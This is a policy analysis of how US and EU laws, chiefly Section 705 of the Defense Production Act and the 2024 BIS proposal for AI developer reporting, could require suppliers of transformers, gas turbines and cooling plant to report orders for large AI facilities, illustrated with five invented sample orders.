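# Legal powers to make transformer, turbine and cooling suppliers report orders for AI facilities

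## The equipment, the orders and what a reporting duty has to do

A supplier reporting duty for AI facilities would require makers of power transformers, gas turbines, switchgear and large cooling plant to tell a government who has ordered their products for sites that train or run AI models at scale. The largest of these sites draw as much electricity as a city, and nobody can build one without this equipment. Buyers usually have to order it years in advance, so a government that could see these orders would learn early where such sites are going up.

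US and EU officials can already demand information from companies under laws written for other purposes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure military supply and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to deal with foreign threats. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the EU's dual-use regulation govern exports that could serve a military purpose. How far these laws cover a transformer for a data center depends on their details.

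Interest in such records comes partly from research on how states could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed that governments use customs data to follow key components of large computing sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) added suppliers' public statements and private disclosures as one of several ways to find hidden AI data centers. A legal duty would let governments penalize suppliers that fail to disclose, instead of relying on their goodwill.

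### What the equipment does and who makes it

Electricity travels long distances at very high voltage, but computers need it at low voltage. Power transformers step the voltage up where a power plant feeds the grid and step it down where a user draws power. The transformer at the power plant is called a generator step-up transformer. Switchgear is the assembly of breakers and switches that routes current around the site and cuts off a faulty circuit before the fault spreads.

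Gas turbines burn natural gas in compressed air to drive a generator. Many AI sites buy their own because they want power before the grid can deliver enough. For example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, starts on its own gas-fired generation and connects to the grid to grow further, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

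An AI site differs most from an ordinary data center in its cooling. A conventional rack of servers uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI, and a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's AI chips uses over 100. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Chillers, which are refrigeration machines the size of a truck or larger, then expel the heat outdoors.

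Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Jaffe (2026) put their August 2026 backlogs at 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts (GW) respectively, though the Mitsubishi figure covers only its largest machines. GE Vernova's backlog of firm orders and paid reservations had reached 122 GW by the end of September, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). The shortage has drawn in other suppliers. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ansaldo Energia of Italy is returning to the US market.

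GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy, which is based in Switzerland and Japanese-owned, also make transformers. Major chiller makers include Carrier in the United States and Daikin in Japan. Manufacturers do not always build in their home countries. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) describes a Siemens transformer factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, and a Hitachi Energy plant due to open in South Boston in 2028. A US law that binds companies operating on US soil would cover the Charlotte factory even though Siemens is German.

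### Why an order shows a site early

*Making the connection* (2025), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives average US lead times (the wait between order and delivery) from its survey for the second quarter of 2025. They were 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 for generator step-up units and 44 for switchgear. In May 2026 pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. But POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes brokers who see no real shortage and blame delays on how utilities buy. If they are right, a buyer who shops more widely gets its transformer sooner, so its order gives less warning of a new facility.

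Lead-time estimates vary more for gas turbines. Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in March 2026 that large machines take more than five years and that one ordered then would on average start running in 2031. A Wood Mackenzie analyst gave six years as the US average in cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The US Department of Energy has given a figure of up to seven. Siemens Energy executives said three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Size and maker must explain part of the spread. Noble estimates only 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026).

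Epoch AI puts construction of a site like Abilene at about two years, or 104 weeks. Even if the equipment were needed only on opening day, a buyer would have to order transformers with a 128-week wait about half a year before construction started, and a turbine with a five-year wait three years before. In practice the equipment has to arrive before opening day, so the buyer must order it earlier still.

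Outside observers start tracking a site long after its equipment is ordered. Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centers, largely from satellite images in which analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database includes a planned site only once construction has begun, and covers an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Order records could fill some of that gap. But some companies build quickly (xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days), and order records would give little warning if such a company already had equipment at hand.

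When a supplier takes an early order, the buyer may not yet have a site or an end customer. According to pv magazine, some firms now pay a premium for factory production slots before they have settled on a site, so there may be no address to report. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova roughly two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A report filed on the day of that order could have named Chevron and the turbines but no contracted data center customer. To be useful, a duty has to start at the slot reservation and require the supplier to update its report when the site and the user become known.

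### Five sample orders

The five orders below are invented test cases for each law. They cover the ways equipment can move within and between the two jurisdictions.

| Sample order | Equipment | Destination | Type of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas turbine made in the United States | AI campus in Texas | Domestic US sale |
| 2 | Power transformer made in South Korea | The same campus in Texas | Import into the United States |
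| 3 | Chillers made in the United States | AI campus in the United Arab Emirates | Export from the United States |
| 4 | Power transformer made in Germany | AI campus in Sweden | Sale inside the EU single market |
| 5 | Gas turbine made in Germany | AI campus in Malaysia | Export from the EU |

In all five, the buyer of record (the party named on the purchase order) is assumed to be a project company set up only for that site, and an AI developer will rent the finished computers from it. This is close to common practice. Epoch AI notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from larger cloud companies, and that the arrangements at individual sites are often secret.

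Orders 2, 3 and 5 cross a customs border, so officials can search for them in customs filings. Orders 1 and 4 have no customs filing. The customs tracking that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposed would therefore miss a US-made turbine bound for Texas, which is probably the order of most interest to a US government.

### Three forms of duty, and where they come from

A one-off survey is a single compulsory questionnaire that an agency sends to a list of firms, usually for a study. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, already runs such surveys. Delivery queues are now so long that one questionnaire to three turbine makers would capture most of the large machines due for delivery into the early 2030s, but the results would quickly become outdated. GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW of turbines in the first nine months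 of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A survey with a January 1 cut-off would have missed all of them.

A standing reporting rule closes that gap by requiring every covered firm to report each covered order, or all its orders each quarter, until the government repeals the rule. This puts a continuing burden on the firms, and the agency has to justify the rule more thoroughly because a permanent rule draws more scrutiny than a single study.

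An administrative subpoena is a demand for records that an agency issues without a judge's approval. If the firm refuses, the agency can ask a court to enforce it. The subpoena suits an investigator who already has a lead, such as a satellite image of a large substation with no known owner, and wants one supplier's file on one customer. It works poorly for discovering sites nobody suspects, because the agency has to know whom to ask and what to ask about.

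The legal source of a duty matters as much as its form. In the United States, a statute is a law that Congress passes. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a power granted by statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can immediately direct an agency to use its existing powers, but it cannot create a duty for private companies unless a statute or the Constitution supplies the authority. The next president can revoke it just as quickly. In the EU, a regulation is itself legislation, usually adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. It binds companies in every member state directly and is closer to a US statute than to a US agency rule.

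### Four questions for every law

The Korean maker in order 2 may have no office in the United States, in which case officials would have to get the report from the importer. A duty that binds only manufacturers would also miss second-hand sales. cash.ch describes a busy trade in used turbines, in which a broker sold two 14.5-megawatt machines for $12.5 million.

Laws differ in which transactions they cover. Some apply to exports, some to dealings with foreign parties, and a few to purely domestic sales. Orders 1 and 4 are the hard cases.

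Legislatures rarely give an agency a general power to demand information. They grant the power for a particular purpose, such as national defense or energy statistics, and a company can resist a demand that falls outside it. The purpose can also limit what the agency does with the answers, including whether it may share them with colleagues who work on AI.

The penalty for failing to report needs to be judged against the value of the sale. A new turbine costs about $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, according to cash.ch, so a 500-megawatt order is worth $1 billion or more. At that scale, a small fixed fine is a minor cost of doing business unless individual managers also face criminal liability.

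### What makes an order "AI-related"

Turbines and transformers are general-purpose goods. GE Vernova has about 100 buyers of gas generating equipment in 25 countries, and 20% of them are data center operators, according to ServerNews. Some of the others may also be buying for data centers, as Chevron's purchase shows. A turbine's design doesn't show whether it will be used for AI, so a duty limited to AI-related orders needs a test for which orders count, and there are two obvious candidates.

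Under a knowledge test, a supplier reports an order when it knows that the equipment is for an AI site, and often it does know. GE Vernova told investors in 2025 that very large data centers had placed $900 million in orders with its electrical equipment business since January (Utility Dive, 2025), a figure it could not have produced without sorting its customers. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, itself announced the purpose of its order for 13 turbines. But a supplier may know that a customer runs a data center without knowing that the site will train AI models, since the same operators also sell ordinary cloud computing. Some orders also come through intermediaries, such as a firm quoted by cash.ch that buys power equipment for data center developers, and a supplier selling to such a firm may never learn more than the firm's name.

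The deeper problem is that a duty triggered by knowledge gives suppliers an incentive not to ask who the equipment is for. The usual remedy is a know-your-customer duty, which requires the seller to identify the customer and check who will use the goods. That is a second legal obligation, and imposing it also requires legal authority.

A size test covers every order above a set number of megawatts, regardless of what the supplier knows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates from Nvidia's server datasheet that 100,000 H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, draw about 130 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise the power of the whole facility to roughly 1.3 times that of the computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which makes about 170 megawatts for the site. A threshold of 100 megawatts would therefore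 correspond to some 60,000 H100s. The computing work that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a 100-megawatt site would hold more computing power over time.

A rule that covered every turbine above 100 megawatts would include ordinary power stations, since buyers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025 with a combined capacity of 100.3 gigawatts, by Noble's count, an average of about 119 megawatts each. It would miss Crusoe's order of 13 turbines, which total 650 megawatts, or 50 each. Applying the threshold to the whole order would cover Crusoe, but not the developers who, according to an equipment dealer quoted by cash.ch, sometimes put more than 100 small turbines of different brands on one site. Each supplier would know only about its own modest order. Finding out that a site's orders add up to a gigawatt requires the site's address, which is the kind of customer information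 that the size test was supposed to make unnecessary.

A rule would need a separate threshold for each type of equipment, because megawatts do not carry over neatly from one product to another. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes and chillers by the heat they remove. Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half its model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

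The two tests work better together. A regulation could presume that any order above a set size is AI-related unless the buyer certifies another use. The buyer, who has the facts, would then have to explain the order, and officials could prosecute a false certificate. For turbines, it would be simpler still to drop the definition and have the makers report every order. At 846 machines a year worldwide, an agency could read the whole list and sort it itself. That would not work for chillers and switchgear, which hospitals, offices and factories buy all the time, so a rule for those products would have to rely mainly on the definition to identify AI orders.

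## The Defense Production Act: compulsory industry surveys

The Defense Production Act applies inside the United States, so officials can use it on order 1, the American turbine bound for Texas, even though it never crosses a border. Three of the Act's seven original titles remain in use. Title I lets the president make companies fill orders that matter for national defense ahead of other customers' orders. Title III lets the president lend, buy and subsidize to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including Section 705, which BIS already uses to send compulsory questionnaires to whole industries.

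### What Section 705 lets officials demand

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may require reports, order people to keep records, inspect books and premises, and take testimony under oath. President Obama delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce in a 2012 executive order, according to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), a Congressional Research Service overview.

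The Act defines a person as an individual, a corporation, a partnership, any other organized group, or a state or local government body. The definition has no nationality test, does not distinguish domestic sales from exports, and covers buyers as well as suppliers. BIS could ask a turbine maker to name its customers, then ask the project company buying the turbines who will rent the computers, which the turbine maker may not know.

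The main limit on these surveys is their purpose. Officials may collect only what is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act, and nothing in the Act regulates data centers. In 2003 Congress specified that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether the US industrial base can support national defense. A study of how many turbines American factories can build, and for whom, fits that purpose well. A running list of AI sites fits only if it helps someone judge industrial capacity.

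Section 705 also requires the president to issue rules limiting its use. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. That check looks easy to pass for AI sites, because Epoch AI's database comes from a private group and is far from complete. Federal statistics on power plants overlap more with a turbine survey, so BIS would have to explain what its questions would add.

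Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. It equals 0.001% of the price of a $1 billion turbine order. The prison term is more serious because prosecutors could seek it against an individual manager. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Section 705 sets no maximum for that punishment.

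Under the confidentiality clause, officials may not publish or disclose information that the president deems confidential or that the supplier asks him to keep confidential. The exception is when the president determines that withholding the information would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

It is less clear whether BIS could pass a list of turbine buyers to another agency's AI staff. Until 1992 the section also contained a paragraph, written for Korean War price controls, that barred disclosure to the public "or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The surviving clause doesn't mention other agencies. The government could argue that Congress knew how to forbid sharing between agencies and did so only for price-control records. A supplier could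 reply that "disclosed" is a broad word, and that violations of the clause are punishable by prison. Showing the list to a foreign government, which might be necessary to check compliance with an AI agreement, would much more clearly be a disclosure and would need the national defense finding.

### Whether this equipment counts as national defense

The Act's major powers all depend on its definition of national defense. In 1950 the term meant the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other departments with a substantial part in defense. Congress has widened it several times since. The current version, which Neenan and Nicastro quote, covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which Congress added in 2003 in the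 same law as the sentence on industry studies. A section of Title I designates energy as a strategic and critical material.

Gas turbines and power transformers clearly fall within energy production and construction, and presidents have used the Act for similar goods. In June 2022 President Biden determined that transformers and other grid components were essential to the national defense. In April 2026 President Trump made the same finding for natural gas transmission, processing and storage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

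A supplier might object that the Act's definition of national defense covers "programs" for energy production, and that a private power plant for a private data center isn't a program. This objection is stronger against a government order to reschedule deliveries than against a survey. BIS studies industries, and the factories that supply AI campuses also supply utilities and military bases, so BIS can ask who has claimed their output without arguing that each purchase is a defense program.

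Chillers are harder to include because they cool computers and produce no energy. BIS would have to argue that AI sites are themselves critical infrastructure, or that data centers and military sites compete for the same machines. It could also study AI computing, which the armed forces use, instead of the equipment. BIS's rules let it question the suppliers of any industry it studies, so makers of turbines, transformers, switchgear and chillers could all receive the questionnaire. Studying a computing supply chain would not be new. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a review by Congress's audit office, lists microelectronics among the sectors that agencies have assessed under Title VII.

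### How a survey runs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its most recent large survey on November 16, 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), which reworks a Pentagon release, describes a questionnaire sent to roughly 500 companies involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The survey follows the rules in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which BIS reproduces on its survey page.

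Surveys often start with a request from another department that wants to know something about an industry. For example, the Pentagon wanted to know why qualifying 3D-printed parts for military use is so slow and expensive. For heavy electrical equipment, the obvious partner would be the Department of Energy, which could ask whether data center orders are delaying equipment for the grid.

**Approval.** BIS must establish the survey's scope and purpose, confirm that both fit its powers under the Act, and check that it doesn't already have adequate data. Its rule is a little stricter than the statute on this last point because it counts data from any "authoritative source", including a private one. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, must also clear questions that an agency puts to ten or more people or companies. A questionnaire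 to the three big turbine makers would fall below that threshold, but OMB presumes that questions to most of an industry meet it.

BIS sends each company a letter explaining the survey's objectives and the confidential treatment of answers. The additive manufacturing survey covers capital spending, how heavily companies use their machines, supplies of powder and other feedstock, and software. BIS's general guide lists facility locations, sales, and suppliers and customers among the usual topics. The guide illustrates how precise an answer should be with a question about which customers order "widget A". A question about which customers have ordered turbines above a certain size would take the same form.

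BIS treats an answer as noncompliant if it gives only aggregate figures when the question asked for specifics. A turbine maker asked for details about its buyers therefore couldn't just state what share of them run data centers. Suppliers also can't refuse to answer because of a non-disclosure agreement, since the rules put the duty to answer above any contract between a supplier and its customer. Contractual secrecy is probably the first objection a supplier to a large AI developer would raise.

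The letter sets the deadline. A company can ask for more time, but the original deadline stands until BIS agrees. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks. BIS can return an incomplete answer and set a new deadline for the missing information.

If a company doesn't respond, BIS can subpoena the same information, and prosecutors can separately charge willful refusal as a crime. Most companies may respond without that pressure. The trade site 3DPrint.com, in *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, guessed that companies would answer because they depend on the Pentagon's business. A chiller maker with few military sales has less to lose by stalling, so BIS might have to use subpoenas more often.

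The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every survey answer as confidential and publishes only combined results. In the instructions for its additive manufacturing survey, BIS promises never to identify a respondent by name and exempts even the fact of its participation from public-records requests. From a survey of AI facility orders, the public would learn how many gigawatts data centers had ordered but not which data centers, though BIS officials would have the full list.

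According to the same instructions, BIS has completed more than 60 surveys and assessments since 1986, or about one and a half a year. It therefore has plenty of experience with the power, but has used it more for occasional studies than for continuous monitoring.

### Trade inquiries as an occasion to ask

BIS also investigates imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. *DPA Updates*, a BIS presentation by Noel, Youssef and colleagues, describes the procedure. An interested company, the head of another department or the Commerce Secretary can start an inquiry. The secretary then has 270 days to report, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees, and any restriction must follow within another 15 days. Investigators look at how much production is needed for defense and critical infrastructure,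 and whether domestic industry can grow to meet expected demand.

The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 inquiry into transformers and their steel cores in May 2020. The inquiry is a useful precedent because it treated transformer supply as a national security question, as a Section 705 study of the industry would also have to do. A new inquiry into transformers or large turbines would give BIS a reason to survey suppliers, who could expect a short deadline because of the 270-day limit on the inquiry.

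A trade inquiry is a weaker reason to demand customers' names. Investigators want to know how much the country imports and whether its own factories could replace those imports, and totals by type of buyer would usually be enough. The best argument for asking for names is the risk of double counting. A developer that reserves production slots with two turbine makers but intends to keep only one appears in both backlogs, which makes demand look larger than it is. An analyst can remove the duplicate only by matching buyers across companies. That would justify asking for the buyer, order size and planned site, but would not so easily justify asking which AI company will rent the finished computers.

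### The sample orders

| Sample order | Who could receive the questionnaire | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| 1: US turbine to Texas | The US maker and the project company | Strong |
| 2: Korean transformer to Texas | The importer and the project company, plus the maker if it has a US presence | Strong for the importer |
| 3: US chillers to the United Arab Emirates | The US maker | Good, if the study covers chillers |
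| 4: German transformer to Sweden | The maker's US affiliate, if it has one | Very weak |
| 5: German turbine to Malaysia | The maker's US affiliate, if it has one | Weak |

Order 1 is the best case for Section 705. The maker has a factory in the United States, the product belongs to energy production, and BIS can ask for customers by name. The answer would identify the project company, and BIS could then send that company a questionnaire. But the rules let BIS exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, and a project company formed for a single site will often be that young when it orders its equipment. BIS could refuse the exemption or wait until the company has been in business for a year.

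For order 2, BIS may exempt any company with no physical presence in the United States. A Korean maker with a US factory or sales office would not qualify for that exemption. If the maker has neither, BIS can survey the importer or the project company, since both are in the country and know what they bought. Customs records would already show the import, but not necessarily who will use the site.

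Order 3 involves an American chiller maker, and a study of its capacity would naturally ask how much it sells abroad. The buyer in the United Arab Emirates would probably qualify for the exemption, and BIS could do little to make it answer anyway, so the report would include only what the chiller maker knows about the buyer.

Orders 4 and 5 concern sales between foreign companies for foreign sites. Many German suppliers have American operations, and "any person" is broad enough to cover those. But the US affiliate may not hold its parent's order files, and a transformer sale from Germany to Sweden reveals little about US industrial capacity. The case for order 5 is slightly better because so few companies make large turbines that a slot sold to Malaysia could be one that an American utility can't have. A survey could reasonably ask Siemens Energy's US business how much of the parent's output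 is available to American buyers. Asking for the name and address of the Malaysian campus would go much further.

### The Act keeps expiring

Congress has always given the Act an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, though not always in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes how the Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and stayed lapsed until a November law extended it to January 30, 2026. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026.

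A stopgap spending law then extended the Act again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the expiry to December 11, 2026. The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026). BIS was still relying on Section 705 when it launched the additive manufacturing survey in November.

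With less than two weeks left, Congress had not agreed on what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported after the Thanksgiving recess that another stopgap looked inevitable but leaders had no clear plan. The White House had asked for one lasting until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A spending stopgap doesn't by itself renew the Defense Production Act, so Congress would have to include the extension again or pass it separately. Congress could also attach the extension to the annual defense authorization bill, which it had not finished either, as it did with the six-year renewal in 2018.

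#### Does Section 705 outlive the Act?

Two provisions of the Act appear to conflict on whether the president's information power would outlast it. Section 705 grants the power while the Act "is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which would seem to extend it to December 11, 2028 if the Act expired on December 11, 2026. But the sunset section ends most of the Act on a fixed date, and Section 705 is not among the four sections it exempts.

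The argument for survival starts from the two-year clause, which would have no effect if Section 705 expired on the same day as everything else. Courts try to avoid reading a statute so that some of its words are pointless, and they often let a specific provision prevail over a general one. The clause also makes practical sense because investigators need time to look into conduct from the Act's final months.

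The argument for termination is that Congress exempted other sections from the sunset but not Section 705, so a promise in Section 705 expires with it. The editors of the U.S. Code print a note under the section that refers readers to the sunset for its termination. The note has no legal force of its own, but it shows how the editors understood the text.

Even if the clause keeps Section 705 in force, the power would probably be narrower. Officials can use it only to enforce or administer the Act, and once Titles I and III have expired, it would apply to little except past conduct. The government could plausibly demand records about a violation from before the lapse. Starting a new industry study would be much harder to defend, although the 2003 sentence describes such studies as part of the same authority.

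A company that ignored a questionnaire before the lapse gains little from either reading, because the next section of the U.S. Code preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over violations that happened before the Act terminated. It is less clear whether a company must answer a questionnaire that arrives before the lapse but is due after it. Congress can also renew the Act retroactively, as it did in August 1991, when it backdated a renewal to October 1990. That might revive the duty to answer, but the Constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that wasn't a crime at the time. It would be safer for BIS to send its questionnaires early and set deadlines before the lapse.

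### What H.R. 7688 would change

In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. Any bill that hasn't passed dies when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

The bill would keep Section 705's broad power and raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000. The new maximum would still be only 0.01% of a $1 billion turbine order. The bill would also raise the fine for leaking confidential answers by the same amount.

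A new restriction would stop the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personally identifiable information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. The name of a project company that ordered a transformer isn't information about a person, so the president should still be able to obtain a customer list. A questionnaire that asked who personally owns or controls the project company would be open to dispute.

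The bill also creates a subcommittee on emerging technology, within the committee that coordinates the Act's use, to consider fields including artificial intelligence. The subcommittee would study how these technologies affect national defense, and its studies could make it easier for BIS to justify a survey about AI computing. The bill does not give the subcommittee its own order-reporting program.

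### One questionnaire or a standing rule

For a one-off survey of turbine and transformer makers, BIS could use the 2003 sentence, its existing rules and a questionnaire much like the ones it already sends. The Act's text also gives some support to a standing reporting rule. Section 705 lets the president require reports "by regulation" and doesn't limit him to one report per company. Section 704 also gives him a general power to issue regulations he considers appropriate to carry out the Act.

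But BIS couldn't simply make its current questionnaire permanent. Part 702 defines a survey as a request that supports both an assessment of an industry and a corresponding study. BIS would need a new regulation to require a report within 30 days of every large turbine order, because the purpose would be to keep a register. The regulation would also need a stronger connection to the Act, because a study ends once officials have learned what an industry can do, while a register of AI sites would have to help administer the Act for as long as it ran.

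Suppliers could also cite Section 723 of the Act, which specifically authorizes the Commerce Department to collect data on offsets, the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons. BIS collects this data every year, and for 2022 it received reports of 27 new agreements from 10 companies, according to Noel and colleagues. A supplier could argue that Congress writes a specific section when it wants to require annual reports. The government could answer that Section 723 exists mainly to produce a report to Congress and does not address how far Section 705 extends. Neither argument is decisive, but the comparison makes it harder to present recurring reports as routine under Section 705.

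Title I provides the best case for a standing rule. Its priorities system lets the government move an order up a manufacturer's queue, and owners of critical infrastructure can ask BIS for help getting equipment on time. BIS issued 47 individual authorizations and directives under that system in 2024, up from 12 in 2015. If a utility asks for a transformer ahead of other customers, officials have to know whose delivery would slip, and they could find this in a current register of orders. Administering Title I clearly fits the purpose that Section 705 requires.

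Unlike an AI reporting rule, a rule on that basis would cover hospitals, utilities and factories as well as data centers, because officials need to see the whole queue to decide who goes first. It would identify AI sites only as a by-product, and a court might become suspicious if BIS asked detailed questions about AI training that had nothing to do with delivery dates. H.R. 7688 would weaken the argument further by limiting Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, leaving BIS with no queue to manage at other times.

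BIS could also repeat the one-off survey. A questionnaire every six months would catch many of the orders that a single survey misses, and each round could rely on the 2003 sentence. BIS would have to define a scope and check existing data every time, and it would need current OMB clearance for its questions. After several rounds with the same questions and no new study, suppliers could fairly argue that the surveys amounted to a standing rule. BIS took a broader view of Section 705 in 2024, when it proposed recurring reports from AI developers.

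## The 2024 proposal to make AI developers report under the Defense Production Act

The 2024 proposal began with *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the most capable AI models they were developing. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The cluster requirement is the closest US precedent for a register of AI sites, although it applied to the clusters' owners, not their equipment suppliers.

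### The order and the first survey

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

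Biden set temporary reporting thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own. Developers had to report a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster had to be reported if it could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and its machines sat in a single data center, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ training operations per second, so the cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or a site of about 170 megawatts.

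The order gave the department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports. BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, and Boak (2024) reported the new duty three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The survey went only to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning such models, so a project company that owned a data center and rented it out may never have received one. The order also required reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide.

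### The proposed rule

BIS published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), on September 11, 2024. It would have amended Part 702, the regulations that govern BIS's surveys, by adding a section on continuing reports. The reporting duty would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches.

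A covered company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire or develop a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The proposal raised the networking speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center, so a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster among several buildings joined by fast enough links.

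Under the proposal, notices were due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and an April notice covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could return it repeatedly. The company had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, although it could ask for more time. Once a company had filed a notice, it had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters, or nearly two years, that it had nothing new to report before it could stop.

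BIS had to ask about training, model weights and red-team results, and it could add other questions. The mandatory topics all concerned models or general security risks. They did not include a cluster's location and computing power, although the executive order specifically required that information, so BIS would have had to ask for it separately.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It planned to collect the reports under the White House clearance that already covered its industry surveys.

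### Does the Act allow recurring reports?

BIS presented the reports as a way to support the defense industry. It argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly use AI, so the government must be ready to keep good models available to them. To do that, officials would need to know which companies are developing such models or have the hardware to do so. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and what dangerous abilities an adversary might exploit. It described the standing reporting requirement as an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry.

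The most common objection was that Biden had turned a wartime production law into a way to regulate AI. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes the comment from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, as typical. The foundation argued that the Act is an emergency statute and should not be used outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production. Several prominent Republican officials had also called the use of the Act in Biden's order unlawful. The Act's policy section weakens the emergency argument, because it refers to meeting defense needs "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies.

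Writing for the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) makes a more careful version of the case in *Executive Orders on AI*. She argues that Congress wrote the Act to secure tangible goods by expanding production, stockpiling and giving some orders priority, and that disclosures about AI models have no real connection to those goals. She criticizes presidents of both parties for stretching the Act, as in President Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

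A demand under Section 705 only has to help officials carry out the rest of the Act; it doesn't have to produce goods by itself. Some parts of the 2024 proposal met that test better than others. Knowing who is developing AI models could help officials decide whether to fund more models, which Title III might allow. Red-team results are harder to connect to anything the Act lets officials do. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the reports vital for ensuring AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The Act sets no such standards, so the announcement would have helped a company argue that BIS wanted to supervise AI developers.

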